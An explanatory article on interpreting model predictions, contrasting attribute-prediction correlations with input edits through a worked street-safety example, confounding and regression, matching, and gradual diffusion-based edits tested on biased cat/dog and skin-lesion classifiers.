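# Explaining a model's predictions by editing input attributes or by correlating attributes with predictions

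## Two ways to ask why a model gave its prediction

Many machine-learning models turn something complicated, such as a photograph or a page of text, into a single number. Urban researchers use models to score how safe a place looks in street photographs. Lenders use models to decide on loans. Companies that build language models use *reward models*, which score answers in place of human judges during training and testing. Explaining a model's number is harder than getting it, because a modern model may compute it from millions of internal variables that mean little to people.

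People who rely on a model usually want its predictions explained in ordinary terms, such as whether litter or trees in a photograph affected its safety score. An *attribute* is a feature of the input that people can name, like litter or the length of an answer. The *predicted property* is the quantity the model outputs, such as a safety score, a class probability or a reward. Linking attributes to the predicted property requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can work even without access to the model's internals.

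There are two common ways to link an attribute to a model's predictions. An analyst can gather many inputs, label which of them have the attribute, and compare the model's predictions for inputs with and without it. This shows whether the attribute goes with high predictions across the dataset. Or the analyst can change the attribute in one input, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. This shows whether the change raises the prediction for that input. The two methods can give very different results, as a small invented example shows.

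### A hundred streets

Suppose a model rates the safety of street scenes by starting each scene at 5 and subtracting 2 points if it contains litter. Greenery does not affect the score. An analyst who does not know this rule runs the model on 100 scenes, 50 with greenery and 50 without. In this city, the green streets also happen to be the tidy ones.

| | Littered scenes (score 3) | Clean scenes (score 5) | Mean score |
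|---|---|---|---|
| 50 green scenes | 10 | 40 | 4.6 |
| 50 bare scenes | 40 | 10 | 3.4 |

The model scores green scenes 1.2 points higher on average than bare ones, and its scores never differ by more than 2 points. The correlation between greenery and score is 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. A larger sample with the same proportions would not change either figure. Most analysts would conclude that greenery is a strong driver of perceived safety.

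When we edit the photographs, adding trees to a bare scene doesn't change its score, which stays at 3 if the street is littered and 5 if it is clean. Removing the litter from a littered scene raises its score from 3 to 5.

Both results are correct. Greenery is associated with high scores in these 100 photographs, so the correlation would help someone guess a scene's score knowing only whether it had trees. But it doesn't show how adding trees would change the score. The reason is that litter is a *confounder*, a second attribute whose presence varies with the first and which also affects the prediction. For litter itself, the two methods agree. Littered scenes average 3, clean scenes average 5, and removing litter adds 2 points. But we couldn't tell from the averages alone that an edit would reproduce the litter gap but not the greenery gap.

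A confounder can also hide a real effect. If the model subtracted 1.2 points for greenery, green and bare scenes would both average 3.4. The correlation between greenery and score would be zero, even though adding trees to any bare scene would lower its score.

The same worry applies to other kinds of input. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, describe a bicycle classifier trained on photographs in which bicycles and cars tend to appear together. If the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars, editing out the cars barely changes its output, but many explanation methods will still attribute the classification partly to cars. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, give an example with reward models. Suppose the very negative texts in a dataset contain more typos. Comparing average rewards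 for positive and negative texts then includes the effect of typos, and can show a large effect of sentiment even when the reward model is insensitive to it.

Greenery may still matter to real safety models. In *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, Tang and Law (2026) objected that existing explanations of such models were largely correlational. They instead edited street scenes from five cities and used a model to score the scenes' safety from 0 to 10. The score rose by an average of 0.65 across 32 edits that added greenery and 0.30 across 25 edits that removed litter. The 95% confidence interval for the litter edits was −0.13 to 0.74, so removing litter may have had no effect. This pattern is roughly the reverse of the invented model's. Tang and Law warn that nobody has validated their scoring model on edited images, so the effect sizes are rough.

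### Two distinctions and four methods

So far the example has contrasted a correlation over a dataset with an edit to one scene. These differ in whether they compare inputs as they are (association) or change them (intervention), and in whether they concern one input or a whole population of inputs. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four possible methods. The table gives each method's result for greenery in the hundred streets.

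| | One input | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| **Association** | Matching: 0 or 2 for a littered bare scene, depending on the match | Correlation: a gap of 1.2 |
| **Intervention** | Single edit effect: 0 | Average edit effect: 0 |

Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and let C be 1 when the attribute is present and 0 when it is absent. The gap in average scores is

E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0],

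where E stands for the average and the bar means "among inputs where". Reber and colleagues call this the naive method. It is one kind of *attribute-prediction correlation*, a term that covers any measure, over a dataset, of how predictions differ between inputs with and without the attribute.

An *edit* is a change to one input meant to alter a chosen attribute. If x′ is the edited version of x, the *edit effect* is f(x′) − f(x), which is the quantity Tang and Law recorded for each scene. The *average edit effect* is the mean of such differences over many inputs, with every difference taken in the same direction. Goyal and colleagues call it the causal concept effect and define it as

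E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)].

Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect. The only new symbol is "do", which means setting the attribute to a value in every input, whereas the plain bar means selecting the inputs that already have that value. In the hundred streets, the average prediction is 4.6 for the green scenes and 3.4 for the bare ones. Putting greenery into all 100 scenes gives an average of 4, because half of them are littered and half are not. Removing it from all 100 also gives 4, so the average edit effect is zero.

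*Matching* differs from the other methods because it concerns a single input but involves no editing. The analyst takes a bare scene, finds the most similar real scene in the dataset that has greenery, and compares the two scores. If a bare, littered scene scores 3, a green scene with the same litter also scores 3, and the difference is correctly zero. If the closest match has similar buildings and a similar sky but a clean pavement, the difference is 2. The result therefore depends heavily on how similarity is defined. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) treats matching and machine-written edits as two approximations to the same single-input effect, and reports that matching can be up to 1,000 times faster. Matching thus aims to estimate the effect of an intervention from associations alone.

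The distinction between one input and a population also matters for edits. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges an explanation of one prediction against the effect for that input, and an explanation of a model's general behaviour against the average effect. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler) points out that an attribute that matters across a dataset may make no difference in a particular image, because something else in the image hides or outweighs it. In the invented model, litter takes off 2 points in every scene, so the average effect matches the effect in each scene. If litter took off 2 points by day and nothing at night, and half the scenes were night scenes, the average effect would be a loss of 1 point, which is wrong for every scene.

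### Pearl's three levels

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions about cause and effect into the following three levels.

*Association* is a relationship we can find by observation alone. For example, sales records can show that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x holds.

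*Intervention* questions are about the effect of an action, such as what would happen to sales if a shop doubled its price. Past sales data alone can't answer this, even if the price doubled once before, because market conditions may have been different then. The probability of y when we set x is written P(y | do(x)).

*Counterfactual* questions look back at a case whose outcome is already known. For example, Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary, and we ask what he would earn if he had finished. An average over other people can't answer this because it doesn't take into account what actually happened to Joe.

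Information from a higher level can answer questions at a lower one. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that data from one level almost always leave some questions at the levels above it unanswered. In the example of the hundred streets, another model could give 4.6 to every green scene and 3.4 to every bare one, regardless of litter. It would produce the same two averages as the original model, and adding trees would raise its scores by 1.2. Someone who has only the averages cannot tell which model produced them.

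Outside knowledge can close the gap. An analyst who knew that litter was the only confounder could compare green and bare scenes with equal litter and get the right answer, zero, without editing anything. But this requires the analyst to have thought of litter and labelled it.

Gat and colleagues require an explanation method to rank one attribute above another only when the first has a larger average effect. They proved that an unobserved confounder can make any method that uses only observed data rank attributes wrongly. If the safety model also adds 0.5 for a street lamp, and lamps are spread evenly over the scenes, the gap in average scores is 0.5 for lamps and still 1.2 for greenery, so greenery ranks higher although it has no effect on the score. Comparisons with edited inputs meet the requirement, but the proof assumes that the edited inputs get, on average, the predictions that a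 true intervention would have produced.

Authors differ on which level a single edit belongs to. Penzel and Denzler place their image edits at the level of intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, phrase the typical counterfactual question as "For this input, would changing A have changed B?", which sounds much like a single edit. Gat and colleagues also put counterfactuals at the top level, but say that true ones can't be produced without complete knowledge of how the text was generated. They call their own edits approximations.

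The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Pearl places counterfactuals beyond the reach of experiments because nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and see how they would have done without it. But anyone can run a model again on an altered photograph. An intervention is therefore enough to find what score the model gives this picture with the litter painted out. What score this street would have received had nobody ever dropped litter there is a counterfactual question in Pearl's full sense, because the edited picture may not show everything else about the street that would have been different, and someone has to know what that is.

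### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" also has a meaning that has little to do with Pearl's levels. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people who receive an automated decision what would have changed it. In their example, a lender turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000, and the applicant learns that £45,000 would have been enough. An ideal explanation describes the smallest change to the input that produces a different output. In their review, *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) call the shared name "somewhat confusing" and use a different abbreviation for each meaning.

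*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes counterfactuals in causal inference from counterfactual explanations. Both are if-then statements whose "if" part did not happen. In causal inference, the researcher chooses the "if" and estimates the "then", for example by asking whether an applicant's race affects the chance of a job interview. In a counterfactual explanation, the "then" is fixed and the researcher looks for an "if", for example by asking what a particular résumé would have needed for the model to predict an invitation.

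Suppose a model gives a bare, littered street a score of 3. A what-if comparison starts from a chosen attribute and returns the change in score from editing it, which is 0 for adding greenery and 2 for removing litter. A search for the smallest change starts from a desired output, such as a score of at least 4, and returns an edit that achieves it, in this case removing the litter. The search does not report that adding greenery has no effect, so it would not answer a question about greenery.

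The search also needs a way to measure the size of a change, which a what-if comparison does not. With a richer model, removing litter and repainting a crosswalk might each raise the score above 4, and neither change is obviously smaller. Wachter and colleagues accept this and suggest that several different explanations will often help people more than the single closest one, partly because the closest may involve something the person cannot change.

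Causal inference usually deals with outcomes in the world, such as who gets a job interview. When researchers run a what-if comparison on a model, as with the littered street, the outcome is only the model's output. The same is true of a counterfactual explanation. Changing the input does cause the output to change, but Shmueli and colleagues still classify counterfactual explanations as correlational, because the model learned its rule from correlations in its training data, and those need not match causes in the world. An applicant who raises her income to £45,000 will get her loan from that model, but she may not have become more likely to repay it.

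## Correlating attributes with predictions across a dataset

Most of the work in correlating an attribute with a model's predictions is labelling the inputs. To test face classifiers, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues paid online workers 1.2 cents a label and gathered about 520,000 labels for 13,000 images in roughly ten hours (*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, 2020). Language models can now do much of this labelling.

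Once the inputs have labels and predictions, there are three common ways to put a number on the association.

| Measure | Formula | Greenery in the hundred streets |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | M₁ − M₀ | 4.6 − 3.4 = 1.2 |
| Point-biserial correlation | (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p)) | 1.2/1 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Regression coefficient | b₁ in f(x) = b₀ + b₁C + error | 1.2 |

Here M₁ is the mean prediction for inputs with the attribute, M₀ the mean for inputs without it, s the standard deviation of all the predictions, and p the share of inputs that have the attribute. As before, C is 1 when the attribute is present and 0 when it is absent.

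The difference in means is the easiest to read because it is in the same units as the prediction. The point-biserial correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable takes only two values. It lies between −1 and 1, which helps when comparing models that score on different scales, but it depends on how common the attribute is. If only one scene in a hundred had greenery, the same gap of 1.2 and the same spread of scores would give a correlation of 0.12.

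A regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. With a single yes-or-no attribute, b₁ equals the difference in means. Regression is useful because it can also include other attributes, each with its own coefficient, and can handle amounts, such as the number of words in an answer. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) measures both text features and rewards in standard deviations, so each coefficient gives the change in reward for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature. When the output is a probability, analysts usually switch to logistic regression, which fits the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is now that probability.

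### Where the 1.2 points come from

We can work out exactly how much a confounder adds to the difference in means. Let U be 1 when a scene has litter and 0 when it doesn't, and fit a regression with both attributes:

f(x) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂U + error.

Least squares guarantees that the errors average zero among the green scenes and also among the bare ones. The two group means are therefore

M₁ = b₀ + b₁ + b₂ × (share of green scenes with litter)

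M₀ = b₀ + b₂ × (share of bare scenes with litter).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

M₁ − M₀ = b₁ + b₂ × (difference between the two shares).

The unadjusted gap is the attribute's own effect plus the confounder's effect times the difference in how often the confounder occurs with and without the attribute. Litter appears in 10 of the 50 green scenes and 40 of the 50 bare ones, a difference of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Greenery has no effect and litter lowers the prediction by 2 points, so the gap is 0 + (−2)(−0.6) = 1.2.

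Statisticians call this Cochran's formula, though according to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), Cochran credited it to Ronald Fisher. Economists call the second term omitted-variable bias. This term is zero if the confounder doesn't affect the prediction or is equally common in both groups.

Adding litter to the regression removes the bias. The equation 5 + 0 × greenery − 2 × litter reproduces all 100 scores exactly, and no other coefficients do, so the coefficient on greenery falls from 1.2 to 0.

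The formula is useful even when nobody has labelled the confounder. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes how researchers informally "sign the bias" by reasoning about the direction of each factor. For example, if litter lowers scores and is rarer on green streets, the raw gap overstates the effect of greenery. Researchers also commonly ask how strong an unseen confounder would have to be to account for a whole result. The two shares can't differ by more than 1, so a single yes-or-no confounder would need an effect of at least 1.2 points to produce the whole greenery gap. If it were only 30 percentage points more common in one group, it would need an effect of 4 points.

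Labelling more scenes doesn't reduce the bias, which depends on the litter penalty and the two shares, none of which changes with sample size. The 95% confidence interval for the greenery gap runs from about 0.9 to 1.5 with 100 scenes, and from 1.17 to 1.23 with 10,000 scenes in the same proportions. The extra labels make the estimate of the gap more precise, but the gap still differs from the effect of greenery, which is zero. Reber and colleagues likewise argue that, for reward models, simply comparing averages generally fails to isolate an attribute's effect even with unlimited data. Labelling the scenes for litter as well would help.

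### What a causal reading requires

A regression coefficient measures an association, which may not be causal. *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) related safety scores for street images to the proportions of 19 elements in each image, such as sky, walls and trucks. Scores were lower where trucks filled more of the image, and the paper interpreted this as a sign that heavy traffic brings noise, pollution and danger. That may be true, but trucks may also be more common on wide industrial roads that score badly for other reasons. Che, Schindler and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze*. They found that people who spent more of their viewing time on vegetation tended to rate a street as safer, and called the analysis exploratory.

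The coefficient equals the average edit effect only if the regression includes every attribute that affects the prediction and tends to occur with the attribute of interest. Balakrishnan and colleagues labelled seven attributes of faces, including age, make-up and hair length, but concluded that they may have missed an important one, earrings. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, warn that several known attributes may be mildly related to a prediction while nobody has discovered the main one. They describe a completeness score, which measures how much of the model's predictive accuracy one can recover from the known attributes alone.

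A simpler check is R², the share of the variation in predictions that the regression accounts for. In the hundred streets, a regression on greenery alone has an R² of 0.36, so something else must explain the rest. But a high R² doesn't prove that the attributes in the regression affect the predictions. If all 50 green streets were clean and all 50 bare ones littered, greenery would predict the scores perfectly and still have no effect on them.

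In that city, adding litter to the regression wouldn't help either. The equations 3 + 2 × greenery and 5 − 2 × litter would fit equally well, so there would be no way to choose between them from the data. The dataset therefore needs inputs with every relevant combination of attributes, but real datasets often lack some. Balakrishnan and colleagues examined a widely used set of portraits of members of parliament and found very few men with long hair and almost no light-skinned women with short hair. If a face classifier does worse on one of these groups, it is hard to know which attribute is responsible.

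Partial overlap causes a milder version of the problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 24 labelled features of answers to predict which of two answers people preferred. The estimated effects of two features, explicit and implicit agreement with the user, were negatively correlated, meaning that a larger effect for one and a smaller effect for the other would fit the data about as well. The paper warns that the individual estimates may be unreliable.

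The form of the regression equation must also roughly match how the model responds to each attribute. Suppose an analyst counts pieces of litter instead of recording whether there is any, while the model takes off 2 points for any amount. If the 10 littered green scenes have four pieces each and the 40 littered bare scenes have one each, both groups contain 40 pieces. Adding the count to the regression then leaves the coefficient for greenery at 1.2, even though the analyst has measured the confounder without error. One remedy is to give each level of an attribute its own yes-or-no variable. Balakrishnan and colleagues did this, with six levels for skin colour, and still found some effects that their equation did not capture.

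Errors in labelling one attribute can reintroduce confounding and make another attribute appear to have an effect. Suppose the labels for litter are wrong in one scene out of ten, at the same rate everywhere. When the regression uses these labels, the coefficient on litter shrinks from −2 to −1.33, and the coefficient on greenery is 0.56 instead of 0.

Finally, the regression should leave out attributes that the attribute of interest influences. Suppose a model gives brighter night scenes higher scores, and street lamps make scenes brighter, so adding a lamp raises the score. But a regression that includes brightness compares equally bright scenes with and without lamps, so the coefficient on lamps drops to zero. Brightness here is a *mediator*, an attribute through which lamps affect the score.

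*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) points out that controlling for a mediator can also create bias. If moonlight also brightens the scenes, then among equally bright scenes, those without lamps tend to have more moonlight. If the model scores moonlit skies higher regardless of brightness, lamps would then appear to lower the score.

Adding a mediator to the regression removes the second term in the formula above, just as adding a confounder does. Whether that term was an error or part of the effect depends on which attribute influences which, and the analyst has to know this from outside the data. *DoWhy* (2021), which describes a software library for causal inference, gives the example of a data scientist who controls for a suspected confounder and gets an effect of zero with a narrow confidence interval. The estimate alone would not have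 revealed that the variable was actually a mediator and that the true effect was 10.

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for anything the attribute influences "almost always a bad idea". *Regression and Causality* (2020) also advises against adjusting for mediators, but it rejects a blanket ban on adjusting for later variables, because some aren't mediators and adjusting for them can help remove confounding.

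### Matching

The regression above gives one coefficient for the whole dataset. Someone who asks about a particular photograph may want an answer for that photograph, and matching can supply one without an edit. If m(x) is the closest match for an input x that lacks the attribute, the estimated effect of adding it is

f(m(x)) − f(x).

"Similar" can mean having the same labels. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, labels each review's opinion of several aspects of the restaurant, such as its ambiance. To estimate how a model's prediction would change if a review were negative about the ambiance instead of positive, one can find another real review that is negative about the ambiance and has the same labels for everything else. Similarity can also be a distance between numerical summaries of whole texts or images. This avoids labelling every other attribute but makes it harder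 to know which attributes the match holds constant.

Matching assumes that, apart from the attribute being studied, the two inputs don't differ in anything that affects the prediction. Two reviews with identical labels may still differ in length or sarcasm, so the similarity measure must include the confounders, much as a regression must include them as variables. Matching doesn't require effects to be linear and additive, but it does require a close match. If no green street in the dataset had litter, a littered bare street could only be matched with a clean green street.

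Matching on an irrelevant similarity measure is no better than not matching at all. Suppose the measure for the hundred streets compares only the colour of the sky, which has nothing to do with litter. The green match for a littered bare street is then clean four times out of five, and the average difference is 1.6 points. For a clean bare street, the match is littered one time in five, and the average difference is −0.4. Averaged over the 40 littered and 10 clean bare streets, the difference is 1.2, the same as the raw gap.

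Gat and colleagues average over several close matches instead of relying on one, which reduces the influence of an odd match but can't correct a poor similarity measure. Averaging over ten green streets with the right sky would still give about 1.6 for a littered bare street.

A regression can also estimate an attribute's effect on the prediction for a single input. *CEBaB* tests a method called the S-Learner, which trains a logistic regression to predict the model's output from all the labelled attributes. The analyst then changes one label and measures how the regression's prediction changes. Because the regression stands in for the original model, the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the two match.

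### What correlations are good for

Correlating attributes with predictions requires no tool for editing photographs or rewriting text. The model runs only on real inputs, which avoids Tang and Law's worry about scoring edited images.

Correlating attributes with predictions also takes only one run of the model over the dataset, however many labelled attributes are studied, whereas editing requires new inputs and new runs for each attribute. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used language models and other automatic tools to label 84 features of each answer in two datasets of human preferences. They trained the same kind of reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset and recorded the probability each model gave to the answer people preferred, both for comparisons it had seen in training and for ones it had not. They then trained a small neural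 network to predict these probabilities from the labelled features and the datasets' background information. For unseen comparisons, the network accounted for 52% of the variation in the probabilities for one dataset and 38% for the other.

In the first dataset, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. A reward model receives only the text, so the writer's identity can affect the score only through the text, for instance through habits of style. Nobody could change the identity alone and measure the effect. The finding is still useful, because researchers can then look for the habits of style that the reward model has learned to score highly.

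In the second dataset, the reward models did worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and others in their English or choice of topics. Unlike the others, almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so explaining the worse performance by education alone would have been misleading.

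Correlations can also suggest attributes that nobody had thought to test. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated the answers. Length was the attribute most strongly associated with the ratings, though the survey had not asked about it. These were human ratings, but the procedure is the same for a model's scores.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses software to propose the attributes. A small neural network learns the main ways paired answers differ, and a language model describes each difference in words. A logistic regression then relates each difference to people's choices, controlling for length. In data from Chat Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, answers that refused the user's request won 31 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues note that they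 cannot be sure these differences cause the choices. Controlling for length is also debatable here. Refusals tend to be short because they are refusals, so length is partly a mediator, and the 31 points may leave out whatever refusals lose by being brief.

A correlation is enough to answer some questions. Suppose a city spends its repair budget on streets that the invented safety model scores below 4. The money would go to 40 of the 50 bare streets and only 10 of the 50 green ones. A resident who complains that bare streets get most of the money would be right, even though the model ignores trees. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue for experiments over observational tests, but they accept that observational tests give useful information about unequal outcomes within a given population.

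But the result may not carry over to another population. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly people's choices favoured various traits in three datasets of human preferences. Politeness had a strength of 0.14 in one, 0.15 in another and 0.01 in the third. The association between an attribute and a model's scores can change even if the model stays the same. In a city where green and bare streets were equally littered, the invented safety model would show no greenery gap.

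## Editing one input and measuring the change in output

The effect of an edit depends only on the model and the two versions of the input, whereas a correlation depends on which inputs are in the dataset. In the invented city, removing the litter from a street adds 2 points to its score, whatever the other 99 scenes look like.

The effect on a single case, such as a drug's effect on one patient, is usually impossible to observe. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that goes back to the statistician Paul Holland. Medical trials compare groups of patients instead, which gives an average effect but not the effect on any one patient.

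A trained model doesn't have this problem, because running it on one photograph leaves it unchanged for the next. (If the output is partly random, as with many language models, the analyst can average several runs.)

The difficulty is in making the second input. Suppose a classifier reads a doctor's notes, and we ask what it would have predicted if the same patient, with the same diagnosis, had gone to a different hospital. The other hospital's notes don't exist, so someone has to write them, and the accuracy of the edit effect depends on how closely they match what those notes would have contained.

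There may also be many reasonable attempts. A restaurant review that praises a cosy room could become one that complains about noise, or gloom, or cramped tables. Gat and colleagues therefore define the effect for one input as an average over possible edited versions,

E[f(X′) | x, do(T = t′)] − f(x),

where x is the original text, T the attribute, t′ its new value and X′ an edited version. *CEBaB* calls this the individual causal concept effect. In practice, one estimates it by making several edits and averaging. If three rewrites lower a predicted rating from 4 stars to 3, 2.5 and 3.5, the estimated effect is −1. As with matches, averaging can't correct a fault that all the rewrites share.

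### Making the edited input

Tables are the easiest inputs to edit because each attribute has its own column. To find out how a lending model responds to income, an analyst replaces £30,000 with £45,000 and runs the model again. *CAFÉ* (2025), which tests whether models have unlearned what their developers wanted them to forget, also starts from a single row and examines what the model would predict if one feature had a different value. Only the edited value changes, though it may be unclear whether other columns should change too.

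Text is harder to edit because an opinion about a restaurant's ambiance may be spread over several sentences. People can rewrite reviews accurately, but this is expensive, and automatic keyword replacement misses most ways of expressing an opinion. Gat and colleagues instead ask a language model to rewrite the reviews. Their prompt gives the attribute's old and new values and lists the confounders to hold fixed, such as the reviewer's opinion of the food. It can also list attributes that the change may affect. To write these lists, the analyst needs a view of which attributes influence which, as in a regression. Unlike a regression, though, the rewrite may hold a confounder fixed even if the list omits it, because the rewrite starts from the original text.

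Images have no columns or words to edit, but one way to edit them is with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* uses a generator called StyleGAN together with CLIP, a model that gives pictures and captions comparable numerical summaries. To add glasses to a face, the method first takes the difference between CLIP's summaries of a caption that mentions glasses and one that doesn't. It then changes the generator's numbers one at a time, keeps those that move CLIP's summary of the picture in the direction of that difference, and ignores those with little effect. The remaining numbers define a direction in the generator's internal space, and moving a face along it should add glasses without changing the rest of the face.

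To check the method, the researchers trained an age classifier on photographs in which nearly all the young people and almost none of the older people had a fringe. Of the attributes they edited, the fringe changed the classifier's output most, as it should have. Because the generator creates the faces, this version of the method doesn't explain predictions for existing photographs.

Tang and Law edited their street scenes with a newer kind of image editor that accepts a photograph and a written instruction. Each instruction followed a template that specified what to change, where in the picture, and in which direction. They kept an edited scene only if it still showed the same place, the change was confined to the intended area, and the result looked realistic and plausible.

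Penzel and Denzler recommend taking new photographs instead of editing existing ones where possible, because the photographer can control everything in the picture. They put a toy stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed it through a full rotation. CLIP matched the photographs to descriptions such as "toy stegosaurus" best when the toy stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Since the toy, background and camera stayed the same, the orientation is a very likely cause of the difference.

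Another option is to edit the model's internal representation of the input. Penzel and Denzler argue against this because a single internal variable often represents several attributes, and people can't tell what changed by looking at the altered variables. There may also be nothing to edit if the model never learned to represent the attribute. With an edited photograph, however, a person can see whether the fur is darker, and editing an attribute the model doesn't use leaves the output unchanged.

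### Gradual edits

Each edit so far has produced a single changed version of the input, but many attributes vary by degree. Penzel and Denzler use a setting that many image editors already have to produce a series of images in which the attribute changes gradually.

These editors are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, a network e predicts the noise in the unfinished picture z. It does this once with the written instruction c and once without any instruction, written ∅. The editor then combines the two predictions:

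ē(z, c) = e(z, ∅) + s × (e(z, c) − e(z, ∅)).

The difference in brackets is the instruction's contribution, and the guidance scale s sets its weight. If s is 0, the instruction has no effect, and if s is 1, the editor uses the prediction made with the instruction. Values above 1 exaggerate the instruction's influence. A second scale controls how closely the result resembles the original photograph, and Penzel and Denzler keep it fixed within each series.

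For a photograph of a light-furred dog, they used the instruction "change the fur color to black" and raised s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15. This gives 92 images, with fur ranging from nearly unchanged to black. The model under study then produces an output for each image.

To summarise the outputs, Penzel and Denzler use a score called the *expected property gradient magnitude*:

(1/N) × Σ |∇f(xᵢ)|.

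Here x₁ to x_N are the images in order, and ∇f(xᵢ) is the rate at which the output changes at image i, estimated from neighbouring images. The vertical bars remove the sign, so rises and falls both count as positive. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two images, the score is the size of the edit effect.

They illustrate the need for a series with an imagined case in which a young person's brown hair turns grey and then white. An age classifier may predict that the person is older as the hair greys, then younger again once it is white, because some young people dye their hair white or platinum blonde. If the probability of "old" over five images is 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, comparing the first image with the last gives an edit effect of 0, the same as for a classifier that ignores hair, even though the output changes by 0.3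 at every step.

Penzel and Denzler did not report this reversal as an experimental result. When they edited a young person's hair in a real photograph, the output for "young" often dropped sharply once the hair was grey enough. They stopped at a guidance scale of 9.75 because stronger edits introduced other visible changes.

The score ignores signs, so one has to plot the outputs to see whether greyer hair raises or lowers the predicted age. Equal steps in s on the plot are not equal steps in hair or fur colour. Even with the same instruction and settings, the fur darkens early in the series in some photographs and much later in others. This makes little difference to the score for an output that only rises or only falls, because the score depends mostly on the total change. However, a prediction that changes at s = 5 in one photograph and s = 8 in another may have changed at the same shade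 of fur.

### Telling a pattern from noise

An output that jumps around at random can also get a high score. Penzel and Denzler therefore test whether the order of the images matters. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, recompute the score each time, and count how often it is at least as extreme as the original score. If this happens in fewer than 1% of the shuffles, they call the result significant.

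Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 92 images. Neighbouring outputs differ by about 0.011, but after shuffling they differ by about a third on average. The original score is far lower than the shuffled ones, which is strong evidence of a pattern. If the outputs were random to begin with, shuffling would make no systematic difference. The test can also detect an output that alternates between high and low, because its neighbouring values differ by more than they would after shuffling.

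A significant result may be unimportant, because the test depends on the order of the outputs and not on the size of the change. A smooth change in output from 0.500 to 0.501 would pass easily. The test also doesn't show that fur colour was responsible. If the editor gradually darkened the background along with the fur, the result would be significant even for a model that responded only to the background.

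### Cats, dogs and moles

To check the method on models with a known bias, Penzel and Denzler trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs. One was trained on cats and dogs of all colours, another on only dark cats and light dogs, and the third on only light cats and dark dogs. The two biased models classified about 93% of new animals correctly when the colours matched their training data, but less than half when the colours were reversed, so they had evidently learned to rely on fur colour.

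The table shows the scores for one light-furred dog. In one series its fur became darker, and in the other its background did.

| Training data | Fur score | Did the fur edit change the predicted animal? | Background score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colours | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 |

Darkening the fur reversed the predictions of both biased models, although the animal was still a dog. Darkening the background did not reverse any prediction. All six scores were statistically significant, even the score of 0.00006, so significance did not distinguish the attribute that mattered from the one that barely did.

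The fur scores are also surprisingly close together. With 92 images, an output that rose steadily from 0 to 1 would score about 0.011, which is what the biased models got. The unbiased model's output never crossed the halfway mark, and a steady rise to 0.5 would score only about 0.0055. The unbiased model scored 0.0099, which suggests that its output went up and down. Someone who saw only the scores could conclude that all three models relied on fur to a similar degree.

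The difference was clearer over the whole test set. Penzel and Denzler edited light and dark animals of both kinds, and the unbiased model's average score was between 0.0009 and 0.0015 in each group, compared with 0.0025 to 0.0047 for the biased models. Scores were generally higher for a small set of photographs whose edits they had checked by eye, so some of the unchecked edits probably failed.

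The second test concerned skin cancer. Doctors had placed large coloured patches next to harmless moles when photographing children, and the photographs ended up in a public archive used to train classifiers. A model can learn from these photographs that a patch means a harmless mole. Penzel and Denzler trained four kinds of network on data in which half of the harmless moles had patches, and on data without patches. They then took ten photographs of melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and gradually blended in patches, using five different patches for each photograph.

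Here they knew exactly what they were pasting and could raise its opacity in equal steps from invisible to solid, without needing a diffusion model. This makes the result easier to interpret than the one for fur.

| Network | Score after training without patches | Score after training with patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
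| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

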